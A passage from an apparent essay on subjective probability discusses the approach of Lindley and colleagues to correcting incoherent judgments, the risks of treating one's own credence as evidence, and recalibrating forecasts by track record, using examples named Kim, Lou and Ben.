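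Savage recognized this difficulty in 1954. He wrote that when opinions conflict, people sacrifice the ones they feel unsure of, but complained that his theory did not make "sure" and "unsure" any less vague. Lindley and colleagues try to make them more precise by assigning a variance to each judgment.

They also allow a person to act as their own observer, and they raise an objection to this. If people can be coherent as observers, why are they incoherent in the first place? And if the observer is incoherent too, a further observer would have to correct the first, and so on without end. They reply that people can often find and correct their own mistakes on reflection, perhaps with pencil and paper. That is plausible for Kim, who only has to notice that 0.7 and 0.5 add up to more than 1, but less so for someone who has to estimate how their own errors are correlated.

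Treating one's own credence as evidence is riskier. The observer who moved to 0.75 started from 0.5 and learned something from the other person's credence of 0.67. If that person applied the same formula to their own considered credence, they would move from 0.67 to 0.75 without learning anything new. Repeating the step would take them to 0.86 and eventually close to certainty.

Correcting a probability judgment by track record is legitimate if the judgment is only a first impression. Suppose Lou feels 0.9 confident of an answer but knows that he has been right only 60% of the time when he felt that way. He can treat the feeling as evidence, like a reading from an unreliable thermometer, and conditionalize on having had it. With a long record and no other relevant evidence, his credence should be about 0.6. He isn't revising a credence that already reflected all his evidence, because the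 0.9 didn't take his track record into account.

Ben's 0.6 for an urn with two blue balls is different because he had already considered his record when he stated it. So Dawid's objection to recalibrating oneself applies to him, and he can't consistently move to 0.78 unless he revises the prior that made the record irrelevant to new urns. Most people are more like Lou, since hardly anyone reviews all their past forecasts before making a new one.

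If Lou starts correcting his forecasts, he should tell the people who use them. The record of his uncorrected forecasts doesn't apply to the corrected ones, so anyone who keeps using it to adjust his forecasts will correct for the same errors a second time.
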